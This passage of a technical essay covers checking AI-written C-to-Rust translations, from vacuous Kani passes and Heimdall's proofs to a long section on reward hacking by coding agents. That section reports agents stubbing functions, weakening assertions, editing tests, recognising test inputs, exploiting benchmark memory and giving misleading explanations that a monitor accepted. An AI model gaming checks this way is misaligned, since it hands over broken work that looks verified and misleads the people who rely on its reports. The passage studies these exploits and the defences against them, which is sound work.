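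One of VERT's released translations computes hexagonal numbers. For an input n, the C program returns n(2n − 1). The Rust program adds up the first n odd numbers, which gives

1 + 3 + 5 + … + (2n − 1) = n².

The difference between the two results is n(2n − 1) − n² = n(n − 1), which is zero only when n is 0 or 1.

| n | C | Rust |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 15 | 9 |
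| 12 | 276 | 144 |

Even a rigorous check cannot distinguish these programs if it covers only the inputs 0 and 1. A bound of one pass through the Rust loop restricts non-negative inputs to those two values, so Kani would correctly report no difference. Raising the bound to two would add n = 2 and expose the error. Turning on unwind checks would also help, because Kani would then report that the loop can run longer than the bound.

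### Passes that mean nothing

VERT's records list the hexagonal-number translation as having passed bounded verification. According to Hassnain, the released harness always runs the Rust translation on 12 and then runs the copy of the C program on either 0 or 1, so it never compares the two programs on the same input. If Kani had reached the assertion, it would have compared 144 with 0 or 1 and reported a failure. It reported success because no run reached the assertion.

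A low loop bound would explain this. The Rust loop needs twelve iterations when n is 12. If the bound is smaller and unwind checks are off, Kani stops following that run partway through the loop and never checks the assertion after it.

A verifier's pass is vacuous if it never reached the assertion or the assertion could not fail. VERT's records contain 90 bounded passes, none of which reached the assertion. Hassnain classifies 81 of them as vacuous but does not explain how the other nine differ. Hassnain found defects in 48 VERT functions, 21 of which had such a pass.

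All 48 had also passed VERT's random testing. The released command for that stage only replays saved inputs, and just two of 506 benchmark programs have any. VERT's records don't show how the original tests were run, so those tests may have been more thorough.

Hardware engineers have studied vacuous passes since the 1990s, and several remedies are standard. The simplest is to replace the assertion with one that always fails. If the verifier still reports success, it never reached that line. Many tools, including Kani, can also report whether any run reaches a given point. A third remedy is to confirm that the preconditions allow at least one input, since any assertion will pass in a harness that requires n to be both above 5 and below 3.

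Even a repaired harness that reaches the assertion would approve the incorrect hexagonal-number translation if it tried only the inputs 0 and 1. Running the verifier on translations known to be wrong tests the whole check, including its choice of inputs, just as mutation testing does for a test suite.

### Testing the checker

Of the 34 C-to-Rust systems in Hassnain's survey, Heimdall is the only one whose developers report testing their check in this way. Heimdall also works on eBPF programs, which suit symbolic execution because the Linux kernel accepts them only if their loops are bounded, and because most of those in the study have fewer than a few hundred lines.

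Heimdall compiles the C and Rust versions to the same bytecode, executes both symbolically, and passes the formulas to a solver called Z3. The programs store data in tables that may hold many entries. Heimdall adds a symbol k for an arbitrary key, so that it doesn't have to list them all. Z3 then searches for an input x and a key k such that

output of C on x ≠ output of Rust on x, or

C's table entry at k ≠ Rust's table entry at k.

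If Z3 proves that no such pair exists, the outputs match on every input and the tables match at every key, under Dasu and colleagues' stated assumptions about kernel calls and unwritten memory.

Heimdall, using Claude Opus 4.6, verified 109 of 115 translations, at an average of 18 minutes and $3.04 each. It verified only some of the functions that the kernel can call in three others, and the remaining three were too large to verify.

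Dasu and colleagues also gave coding agents 51 of the programs without Heimdall's checks and told them to continue until they believed the Rust was equivalent. Every translation compiled, but depending on the model, only 6 to 11 were equivalent. With Heimdall's checks, Opus 4.6 produced 50 equivalent translations. Across all the experiments, 27% of the equivalence failures came from translations that kept a value in a different kind of storage, which may matter little in practice because it affects only programs that read that storage.

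To test the symbolic execution, the researchers compared 43 kinds of instruction with a separate interpreter on 200 random inputs each. The only discrepancy came from a bug in the interpreter. They then ran ten network programs in the Linux kernel on 200 packets each and found no differences. To test the equivalence checker, they made 119 small changes to bytecode that altered what a program did, and the checker caught all of them. If these changes were a random sample of possible errors, the 3/n rule would put the share it misses below about 2.5%. Real translation errors may be harder to catch than single changes to bytecode.

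Symbolic execution follows one run at a time, so it misses errors that appear only when several processors run a program at once. If two processors add 1 to the same counter simultaneously, one addition can be lost unless the program uses an atomic instruction, which nothing can interrupt. A translation that used an ordinary addition instead would still pass the Z3 equivalence check. Heimdall therefore counts the atomic instructions in both versions and rejects a translation that has fewer. Dasu and colleagues call this a coarse heuristic, since a translation could have the right number of atomic instructions in the wrong places.

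A proof about a program's input and output needs a model of the outside world. Heimdall models 56 kernel functions and gives both programs the same symbolic results from them. A proof about an ordinary program that reads files would need similar models of the operating system, including what happens when a disk is full or a file disappears. The proof would not cover any such failure that the models leave out.

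### Deductive proof

Some loops have no small bound. The hexagonal-number loop, for example, can run 32,768 times before the C version's result overflows a 32-bit integer. A deductive proof covers all of these cases by induction, without unrolling the loop.

Suppose someone repairs the Rust loop so that pass number i adds 4i − 3 instead of 2i − 1. The claim to prove is that the total after i passes is i(2i − 1). This holds at the start, when both are zero. If it holds after i passes, the next pass gives

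i(2i − 1) + 4(i + 1) − 3 = 2i² + 3i + 1 = (i + 1)(2(i + 1) − 1),

which is the same claim for i + 1. The repaired loop is therefore correct for every n from 0 to 32,768. The proof needs both limits. For n = −1, the C returns 3 but the Rust loop never runs and returns 0, and above 32,768 the C has undefined behavior.

The same argument fails for the defective loop. Its next pass gives 2i² + i + 1, which equals the required 2i² + 3i + 1 only when i is 0. The induction therefore first fails at the second pass, which is also where the outputs start to differ.

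If both programs have loops, the proof usually needs a simulation relation, a statement that links the state of one program to the state of the other. Suppose a C loop adds the numbers in a list to a total s, using an index i, and a Rust loop takes numbers from the list one at a time and adds them to a total t. The relation is that s = t and that Rust has taken exactly i numbers. The proof then has three parts:

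- The relation holds when both programs start.
- If it holds and both programs take one more step, it still holds.
- If it holds when one program finishes, the other finishes too, with the same output.

*VOC* (Zuck, Pnueli and colleagues, 2003) gives a general proof rule of this kind for compiler optimizations that keep a program's structure, and another for many optimizations that change it. An agent that translates a whole program may change the structure much more. If it replaces a linked list with a growable array, the relation must require the array to hold the list's values in the order of the links, and every function that changes the list must preserve the relation.

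Finding such relations used to require experts. A language model can propose one and write the proof, and a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq can check every step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers this one of the best uses of language models because a small, verified program will reject any invalid proof, however convincing it looks. People still have to read the theorem's statement, because the checker does not verify that it is the theorem the team needed.

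### A Linux parser with a history

Runtime Verification combined fuzzing with deductive proof in its port of a Linux parser that reads a USB camera's description of its video formats. The parser had a buffer overflow in 2008 and a similar flaw in 2024 that attackers used to unlock phones. *Hardening Linux's C Code* (Klaus, 2026) describes four steps: extract the C code from the kernel, rewrite it in safe Rust, fuzz the two versions against each other, and prove properties of the Rust version in Lean.

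The fuzzer found that the two versions could compute different sizes for a video frame. The C code calculates the size by multiplying three numbers from the camera, and the product can overflow. The kernel's build settings make an overflow wrap around, but the harness had compiled the C without them. With those settings, the two versions agreed on all 54,019 runs.

For some descriptions, however, the original code calculates a size that is much too small or even zero, and the Rust translation reproduces the error. An equivalence check cannot detect a mistake that both versions share. Klaus found this one by examining the calculated size itself, and Linux developers have since reviewed a set of fixes.

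The Lean proofs cover only the Rust version. One shows that the parser has no undefined behavior on any input, which safe Rust already mostly guarantees. A more ambitious proof, that the parser never panics on a well-formed description, was still incomplete in August 2026. The engineers had finished its central part, which shows that the parser never counts fewer items than it later writes. This rules out the mismatch behind the 2024 vulnerability.

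AI systems wrote many of the proofs. One of these systems disproved a statement that the engineers had thought obvious. It found a case in which a running total could overflow, so the engineers added the missing limits.

No theorem relates the Rust code to the C code. The evidence that they behave the same still comes from fuzzing, with far fewer runs than Google used to fuzz its GIF port.

### 123 libraries that do not crash

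Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a far larger set of proofs. Working with the verification company Theorem, Anthropic had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries in OSS-Fuzz, Google's public fuzzing project. Each library in the project comes with small programs that feed it a fuzzer's inputs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 of these programs. They show that each program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.

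The proofs apply to compiled code for RISC-V, a type of processor, so they don't depend on the compiler being correct. They total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). Nobody could read that much, so trusting the proofs means trusting the proof checker. According to a Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the XML library libexpat.

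A proof that a program never crashes is different from a proof of equivalence. In the notation used earlier, with S for the source program and T for its translation, the two statements are

security: for every input x within the size limit, T(x) contains no crash or memory error;

equivalence: for every x in D, T(x) ⊆ S(x).

Neither security nor equivalence implies the other. A program that ignores its input and exits at once satisfies the security statement. VERT's hexagonal-number function also satisfies it for any n small enough to avoid overflow. An equivalent translation can still be insecure, because it copies the original's flaws, such as Bun checking a certificate against the wrong name.

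OpenNET also reports a stronger result, a proof that the zlib compression code in Linux conforms to RFC 1950, the published description of its format. Even such a proof would not show that a Rust version produces the same files as the C version. The format allows many compressed versions of the same data, so two correct compressors can produce different output.

The method could probably also prove equivalence. Since the proofs rule out failed assertions, a team could write a test program that runs the C and Rust versions on the same input and asserts that the results match. A proof that the assertion never fails would establish equivalence up to the size limit. The proof would need to cover both versions at once, and someone would have to check that the assertion was reachable and compared every observable behavior.

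### What a proof assumes and when to buy one

The value of an equivalence proof depends on its definitions of valid inputs and observables, and on the tools that turn programs into formulas. VERT relies on the WebAssembly compiler and rWasm to copy the C program correctly, and Runtime Verification relies on two tools that convert Rust into Lean. A team also has to ship the same program it proved equivalent. In Klaus's project, one missing compiler setting changed what the C code did.

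These assumptions are easier to examine than the gaps in a test suite because most of them can be written down. But testing exercises the real operating system and hardware, and it can cover programs with concurrency and network connections, for which proof is still difficult. Finding errors in an early draft also takes less effort with testing, which is why VERT tries random inputs before it calls Kani. A failed proof attempt may identify only a step that the prover couldn't complete, without producing an input that exposes an error.

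Until recently, cost usually settled the choice, because a proof could take experts years and changing the code could mean redoing much of the proof. Heimdall's proofs cost about $3 per program, less than an hour of a programmer's time. Kleppmann argues that cheap proofs would remove the need for people to review AI-generated code, since the AI could prove its code correct instead. The flawed frame size in the Linux parser is a reason for caution, because a proof of equivalence would not have caught it.

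Ports are still a good place to start, because writing a specification is often the hardest part of verification and the source program already provides a detailed one. Small functions that read untrusted files are the best candidates, since they rarely need concurrency and attackers will look for inputs that the tests missed. For a runtime like Bun, which combines a large C++ engine with file and network access, a team could prove one function at a time that the port preserves its behavior, but would still need to test how the functions work together.

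## How agents exploit gaps in a test suite

A defective translation can pass every test for four reasons. The agent may have made an honest mistake that no test covers. It may have overfitted, adjusting the code after each failure until the tests passed but never finding the general rule. It may have taken a shortcut that satisfies the check without doing the task, or it may have changed the tests.

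Suppose a C function returns the number of days in February, and its suite checks only 2023 (28 days) and 2024 (29 days). Each faulty translation below has a perfect pass rate:

| Cause | What the translation does | 2024 | 2026 | 2028 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (correct) | Follows the calendar | 29 | 28 | 29 | 28 |
| Honest mistake | Adds a day if the year divides by 4 | 29 | 28 | 29 | 29 (wrong) |
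| Overfitting | Adds a day in every even year | 29 | 29 (wrong) | 29 | 29 (wrong) |
| Shortcut | Adds a day only in 2024 | 29 | 28 | 28 (wrong) | 28 |
| Changed test | Never adds a day, and the 2024 test now expects 28 | 28 (wrong) | 28 | 28 (wrong) | 28 |

No single year exposes all four faults, but 1900 and 2028 together do. The original 2024 test would also have caught the last fault if the agent had left that test alone.

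Bun's four documented regressions look like honest mistakes. Overfitting can also happen without bad intent, because a repair loop favors changes that make the tests pass. Taking shortcuts and changing tests are forms of reward hacking, which *EvilGenie* (2025) defines as optimizing a reward signal at the expense of the designer's intent. That study observed explicit reward hacking by two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

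### Why optimization finds the gaps

Let V be the tests that an agent can run, and let its reward r(T) be the share of V that its translation T passes. If two translations give the same results on V, then

r(T₁) = r(T₂),

however differently they behave on other inputs. An optimizer that maximizes r therefore gains nothing by preserving behavior that no test in V observes.

An agent may then choose between honest work and a shortcut based on effort, and shortcuts often take less. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) gives agents software tasks that take many hours, including rewriting Kubernetes, a system that manages programs across many computers, in Rust. Attempted exploits used 5% to 45% as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) as honest work on the same task.

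Optimization also happens during training, when reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) measures this by training four open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on 1,461 hard programming problems. A lenient evaluator with a known loophole supplies the reward, while a strict evaluator checks the same programs but has no influence on training. If every program that passes the strict evaluator also passes the lenient one, the difference between the two pass rates is the share of programs that passed only because of the loophole.

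A team porting a program can make the same subtraction if it keeps a stricter check outside the repair loop.

### Shortcuts in real ports

Before the new program could run any tests, Bun's Claude agents replaced functions that had compiler errors with stubs, which compile as long as their types are right. Sumner wanted every crate, Rust's term for a package, to compile, and the agents treated this as permission to take the shortcut.

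The agents also began writing long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation and to have the code fixed instead. He reports that the stubs and the comments stopped within a few hours. A stub without a comment could still pass review, because the rule covers only workarounds that an agent explains.

An audit of Anthropic's API port found more than 100 weakened assertions. A weakened assertion might accept any non-empty reply where the original required specific text. Some loosening can be legitimate, for example if a test required Python's way of writing an emoji. But someone has to judge each change, because the pass rate doesn't show which ones are legitimate.

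An engineer on the same project rejected a fix that had passed the local verifier. The new service was meant to fetch a text, but the fix copied the text into the service instead. The old and new services would match until somebody changed the original text, and then the new service would keep using the outdated copy. The verifier could not detect this because it compared results without checking where they came from.

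### Tests that no honest program can pass

On an ordinary task, someone has to read a passing program to find out whether it solves the task or exploits the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removes this ambiguity by taking problems from two existing benchmarks and having a model alter the tests so that they contradict the task. The "one-off" version makes a single expected answer wrong, while the "conflicting" version requires two different answers for the same input. The agent's instructions give the written task priority over the tests, so any pass counts as cheating.

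The easier set has 103 programming-contest problems, and the harder one has 349 bug repairs in real Python projects. For the repairs, the researchers discarded any altered test that passed with the known correct fix or with no fix at all. Agents could submit up to ten times. They could read and edit the tests, although their instructions forbade editing.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off repair tasks but only 2.9% of the one-off contest problems. On the conflicting repair tasks, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50%, and OpenAI's o3 passed 49%.

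The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder, an open model, edited the tests in at least 79% of their successful cheats on the conflicting repairs. OpenAI's models more often left the tests unchanged. Some of the programs they wrote recognized a test's input and returned the expected answer. Others kept a hidden record of earlier calls so that they could return different results for the same input, or redefined equality so that a comparison always succeeded.

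Agents cheated more often on tasks whose original versions were easy. Zhong and colleagues suggest that this is because cheating in a complicated codebase also requires understanding it.

ImpossibleBench doesn't measure how often agents cheat in normal work, since few real test suites contain deliberate contradictions. But ports produce impossible tests by accident, as in the seven AdaTrans problems where the C programs do not reproduce the stored answers. As in ImpossibleBench, an agent that has no way to report the conflict must either fail the test or cheat to pass it.

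### GPU kernels that skip the work

The most detailed record of shortcuts in translation comes from kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. In the benchmark KernelBench, a model receives code written with PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and must produce a faster kernel with the same output. The PyTorch code is both the source program and the oracle for checking the kernel's output. The score rewards speed as well as correctness, so a translation that skips work has an advantage.

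Sakana AI's "AI CUDA Engineer" was an early example. In February 2025, the company announced speedups of 10 to 100 times, which outside analysts failed to confirm. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company then admitted that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in some cases.

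*Kevin* (2025) describes a related flaw in KernelBench. The harness ran the PyTorch code first, and the new kernel then received the same block of memory for its output. That memory still held the right answer, so a kernel that computed only part of the result could pass. Running the new kernel first fixed this.

Sakana researchers Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) later examined the problem in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. They translated 95% of 200 KernelBench tasks into kernels that passed, then optimized them. The average speedup was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 times after they excluded every task with an exploitable flaw. Some exploits had produced false speedups of 50 to 120 times.

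Agents can also pass tests by calling the original program instead of translating it. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six kinds of hack that appeared during training. In one, the translation runs the PyTorch operation it should have replaced. In another, it runs that operation and passes the result through a kernel that copies it unchanged. Comparing outputs cannot expose either hack, because the original program produces the output.

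A Rust port of a C program could also call the original code, since each language can call the other. Some teams build such calls in deliberately. LiteLLM's gateway falls back to its Python code if the Rust code fails, so a test that checks only the reply can pass when the Rust code is broken. The tester has to check the label that shows which version answered, or remove the old program before the final run.

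### Telling a shortcut from a mistake

A translation that adds a leap day only in 2024 might be a deliberate trick or a hasty fix, and its output is the same in both cases. A high pass rate followed by failures on new inputs is therefore not evidence that the agent meant to exploit the tests.

Code that detects a test is better evidence that an agent is exploiting the suite. In one of Zhong and colleagues' examples, Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote a function that counted its own calls and returned a different answer on the second call. The counter had no obvious legitimate use in a database tool, and a comment named the test it was for.

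A kernel written by GPT-5.5 is a less clear case. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked the model to speed up ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. The standard tests use random numbers between 0 and 1, which ReLU leaves unchanged. When the input had exactly the dimensions used in the test, the kernel returned it unchanged, for an apparent 374-fold speedup. For inputs of any other dimensions, it computed ReLU correctly.

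The correct version shows that the model could do the task. But the prompt included the test inputs and asked for speed, so the model may have treated the range of those inputs as part of the specification. Fixing the dimensions in advance is a normal way to make a kernel faster, but assuming that no number is negative leaves out what ReLU is for, which is setting negative numbers to zero.

An agent's explanation of its code can also mislead. In one ImpossibleBench task, Claude Opus 4.1 had to stop a program from relying on outdated option names, but the altered test required an outdated name to take priority over the new one. The agent did what the test required and described this as backward compatibility. A second model monitoring the agent accepted the explanation. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the agent had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task.

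A plan to fool the test, written in the model's reasoning, or a false statement about it afterward would be stronger evidence of intent. The absence of such a plan proves little, because a model doesn't necessarily write down everything that affects its answer. Bun's stubs look more like the result of agents following a bad instruction literally, since the agents explained the workarounds at length where any reviewer could read them.

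### What happens on longer tasks

Ports are long tasks, and *SpecBench* (2026) finds that visible tests become less reliable as programs grow. It gives an agent a written specification and a set of visible tests, each of which exercises one feature. Held-out tests use the same features in combination, as real users would. All the leading agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap between the visible and held-out pass rates grew by 28 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code size. On that trend, doubling a program's size adds about 8 points to the gap.

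The trend can't continue indefinitely because the difference can't exceed 100 points. *SpecBench* treats the whole difference as reward hacking, which is too broad. An agent that implements two features correctly but makes an honest mistake in how they interact will also pass the visible tests and fail the others. A port may do better than these figures suggest because the source program shows how its features work together, while a written specification may leave that out.

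Longer tasks also give agents more time to look for weaknesses. Some exploit attempts in *SWE-Marathon* took more than 30 or 40 steps, including one in the Kubernetes task that used a Rust build script, which runs while the program is being built. The researchers audited 20 tasks and found that 15 had at least one run with an attempted exploit. This count doesn't show how often agents tried, because a single attempt in any run was enough to include a task. None of the attempts earned a reward.

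### Protecting and hiding the tests

The simplest defense is to make the tests read-only. When Zhong and colleagues did this, agents solved ordinary tasks about as well as before but could no longer pass by editing a test. The change helped most with models such as Claude Opus 4.1 that mainly cheat by editing tests. Models could still cheat by writing code that recognizes a test.

Making tests read-only causes a problem in a port, because some tests refer to internal functions that no longer exist and have to change. A team can let a separate agent or a person make those changes and keep a record of each one. Even when the test files are protected, the agent may be able to alter the tools that run them. *SWE-Marathon* mentions writable compilers and expected-answer files among the weak points. The final run should therefore use clean copies of the tests and tools on a machine the agent has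 never controlled.

Testing a piece of code inside the complete program closes other gaps. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) runs each kernel within a full machine-learning system and measures the time from outside, so a kernel cannot improve its score by changing the timer or by finishing its work after the timer stops. This kind of test is slower and makes faults harder to locate.

Hiding the tests reduced cheating in ImpossibleBench to almost zero, but agents also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks. That drop in performance may be smaller in a port, where an agent can run the source program to see what output a hidden test probably requires.

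Zhang and colleagues made their hidden tests simply by rerunning each kernel on the standard inputs multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1. Multiplying by −1 exposes the ReLU shortcut. Changing the input dimensions would have missed it, because that kernel switches to its correct version whenever the dimensions differ from the test's. The hidden tests changed the result on 14% of the 250 problems, but they also catch unintentional numerical errors, so 14% is not a rate of cheating.

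Zhang and colleagues warn that a model could anticipate three fixed multipliers, or adjust to them if it learns which hidden test it failed.

### Trying to fool the judge

Anthropic's migration guide recommends running the test suite, which it calls the judge, on the original program and then on deliberately broken code. The first run reveals any tests that the original fails, which would force agents to change the program's behavior in order to pass. The second reveals faults that the suite would also miss in an agent's code.

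The choice of broken code matters. Changing one operator, as in ordinary mutation testing, imitates an honest mistake. To find out whether a judge resists shortcuts, a team should also give it programs that take them:

- a version in which every function is a stub;
- one that returns the recorded answers for the test inputs and nothing else;
- one that calls the source program;
- one that leaves its output memory untouched.

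The last of these would probably have exposed the KernelBench flaw before any model found it.

Each bad program takes little time to write and one run to test, so this check is quick. But it can show only that the judge rejects the shortcuts somebody thought of. NIST, the US standards agency, similarly advises that scoring functions in agent evaluations must capture the evaluator's intent and resist gaming.

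A fair judge also needs a way to mark a test as wrong. Zhong and colleagues varied the instructions on the conflicting tasks and, in a separate experiment, let agents stop and ask for human help. The table shows the share of impossible tasks that agents passed, so lower is better.

| Change | Tasks | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose to strictest instructions | Contest problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
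| Loose to strict instructions | Bug repairs | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Loose to strict instructions | Bug repairs | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to stop and ask | Bug repairs | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and ask | Bug repairs | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The strictest instructions were to stop and explain if a test contradicted the task. They nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on short problems but had much less effect on repairs in large projects. On those repairs, the option to stop reduced cheating by OpenAI's models far more than the instructions did, but it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. It also slightly reduced performance on ordinary tasks.

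Letting the models try again after feedback on failed submissions raised their average pass rate on ordinary repairs from 80% to 83%, but also raised their average cheating rate on impossible ones from 33% to 38%.

### Reviewers and people

Adversarial review uses a separate agent whose only job is to find faults. In Bun's port, each reviewer saw the changed code without the author's reasoning and was told to assume the code was wrong. Withholding the reasoning is sensible because a plausible explanation can persuade a reviewer to accept a bad change, as in the backward-compatibility case. In Anthropic's guide, reviewing agents also check that rewritten tests are no weaker than the originals.

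Bun's reviewers caught serious memory errors but missed the 19 known regressions. Reviewing every change twice also takes a lot of computing. The port, including the reviews, cost about $165,000 at list prices before the merge.

Measured detection rates vary with the task. Zhong and colleagues asked two Claude models to identify cheating in records of agents' work. On contest problems, the models caught 86% to 89% of it. On the larger repair tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% and Claude Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%. If two independent reviewers each caught 60%, together they would catch 84%. But two copies of one model are likely to accept the same bad arguments, so adding a second copy will usually help less than adding an independent reviewer.

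Lange and colleagues used models to predict which kernels were faulty. Their three specialized reviewers were right 73% to 82% of the time on balanced samples, where guessing would score 50%. That accuracy is useful for deciding which kernels to test first, but too low to replace the test. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) combines automatic checks of running kernels with a model that reads their code. It rejected 589 submissions, 14.5% of the total, as exploits. The most common exploit was to calculate at lower precision than the task required and convert the result back, which passes because the comparison has to tolerate small rounding errors.

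People can recognize that a fix defeats the purpose of a service, as the engineer did with the copied text. The main drawback of human review is the time it takes. Anthropic says many successful AI projects rely on a "generator–verifier gap", where solutions are hard to find but easy to check, as in Sudoku. In its API port, however, checking the code took far longer than writing it. A person who can't read a million lines can at least read every change to a test, an expected answer or a comparison rule, where a small edit can hide the most problems.

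### Whether better models are solving the problem

There is evidence that the problem is shrinking. In *ImpossibleBench*, Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. Better instructions reduced one model's cheating rate from 92% to 1%, and one new rule stopped the stubs in Bun. In *SpecBench*, the larger models had smaller gaps between their scores on visible and held-out tests.

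In the newest kernel results, from May 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. After applying the hidden tests and a fairer speed comparison, they had two models review the 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch. Both reviewers flagged six. Two of those were legitimate, leaving only four hacks. Removing the test inputs and their dimensions from the prompt eliminated those four.

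However, the count of four hacks in 453 includes only those that both reviewers noticed after the hidden tests had removed the easier cases. GPT-5.5, the best model in the study, wrote the ReLU shortcut. In ImpossibleBench, GPT-5 scored highest on ordinary repairs but still cheated on most of the impossible ones. More capable models generally cheated more, except for the newer Claude models.

Models also cheat on tasks that are possible to solve. *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* reports that on GSO, a benchmark in which agents make real software faster, leading models exploited the evaluation and removed features to fake gains on realistic problems. In *SWE-Marathon*, agents attempted exploits on three-quarters of the audited tasks, but the exploits failed to earn rewards. That failure reflects the benchmark's defenses at least as much as the models' behavior.

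Instructions seem to help most on short tasks with a clear specification, where they have almost no downside. With instructions, agents still cheat at a substantial rate on large projects, which is where teams now use agents for ports. The figures come from different tasks and scoring rules, so they don't establish a trend across model generations, and stronger models have appeared since May. A more direct test would be to give successive models the same port with the same weak suite, then count the shortcuts in each translation.
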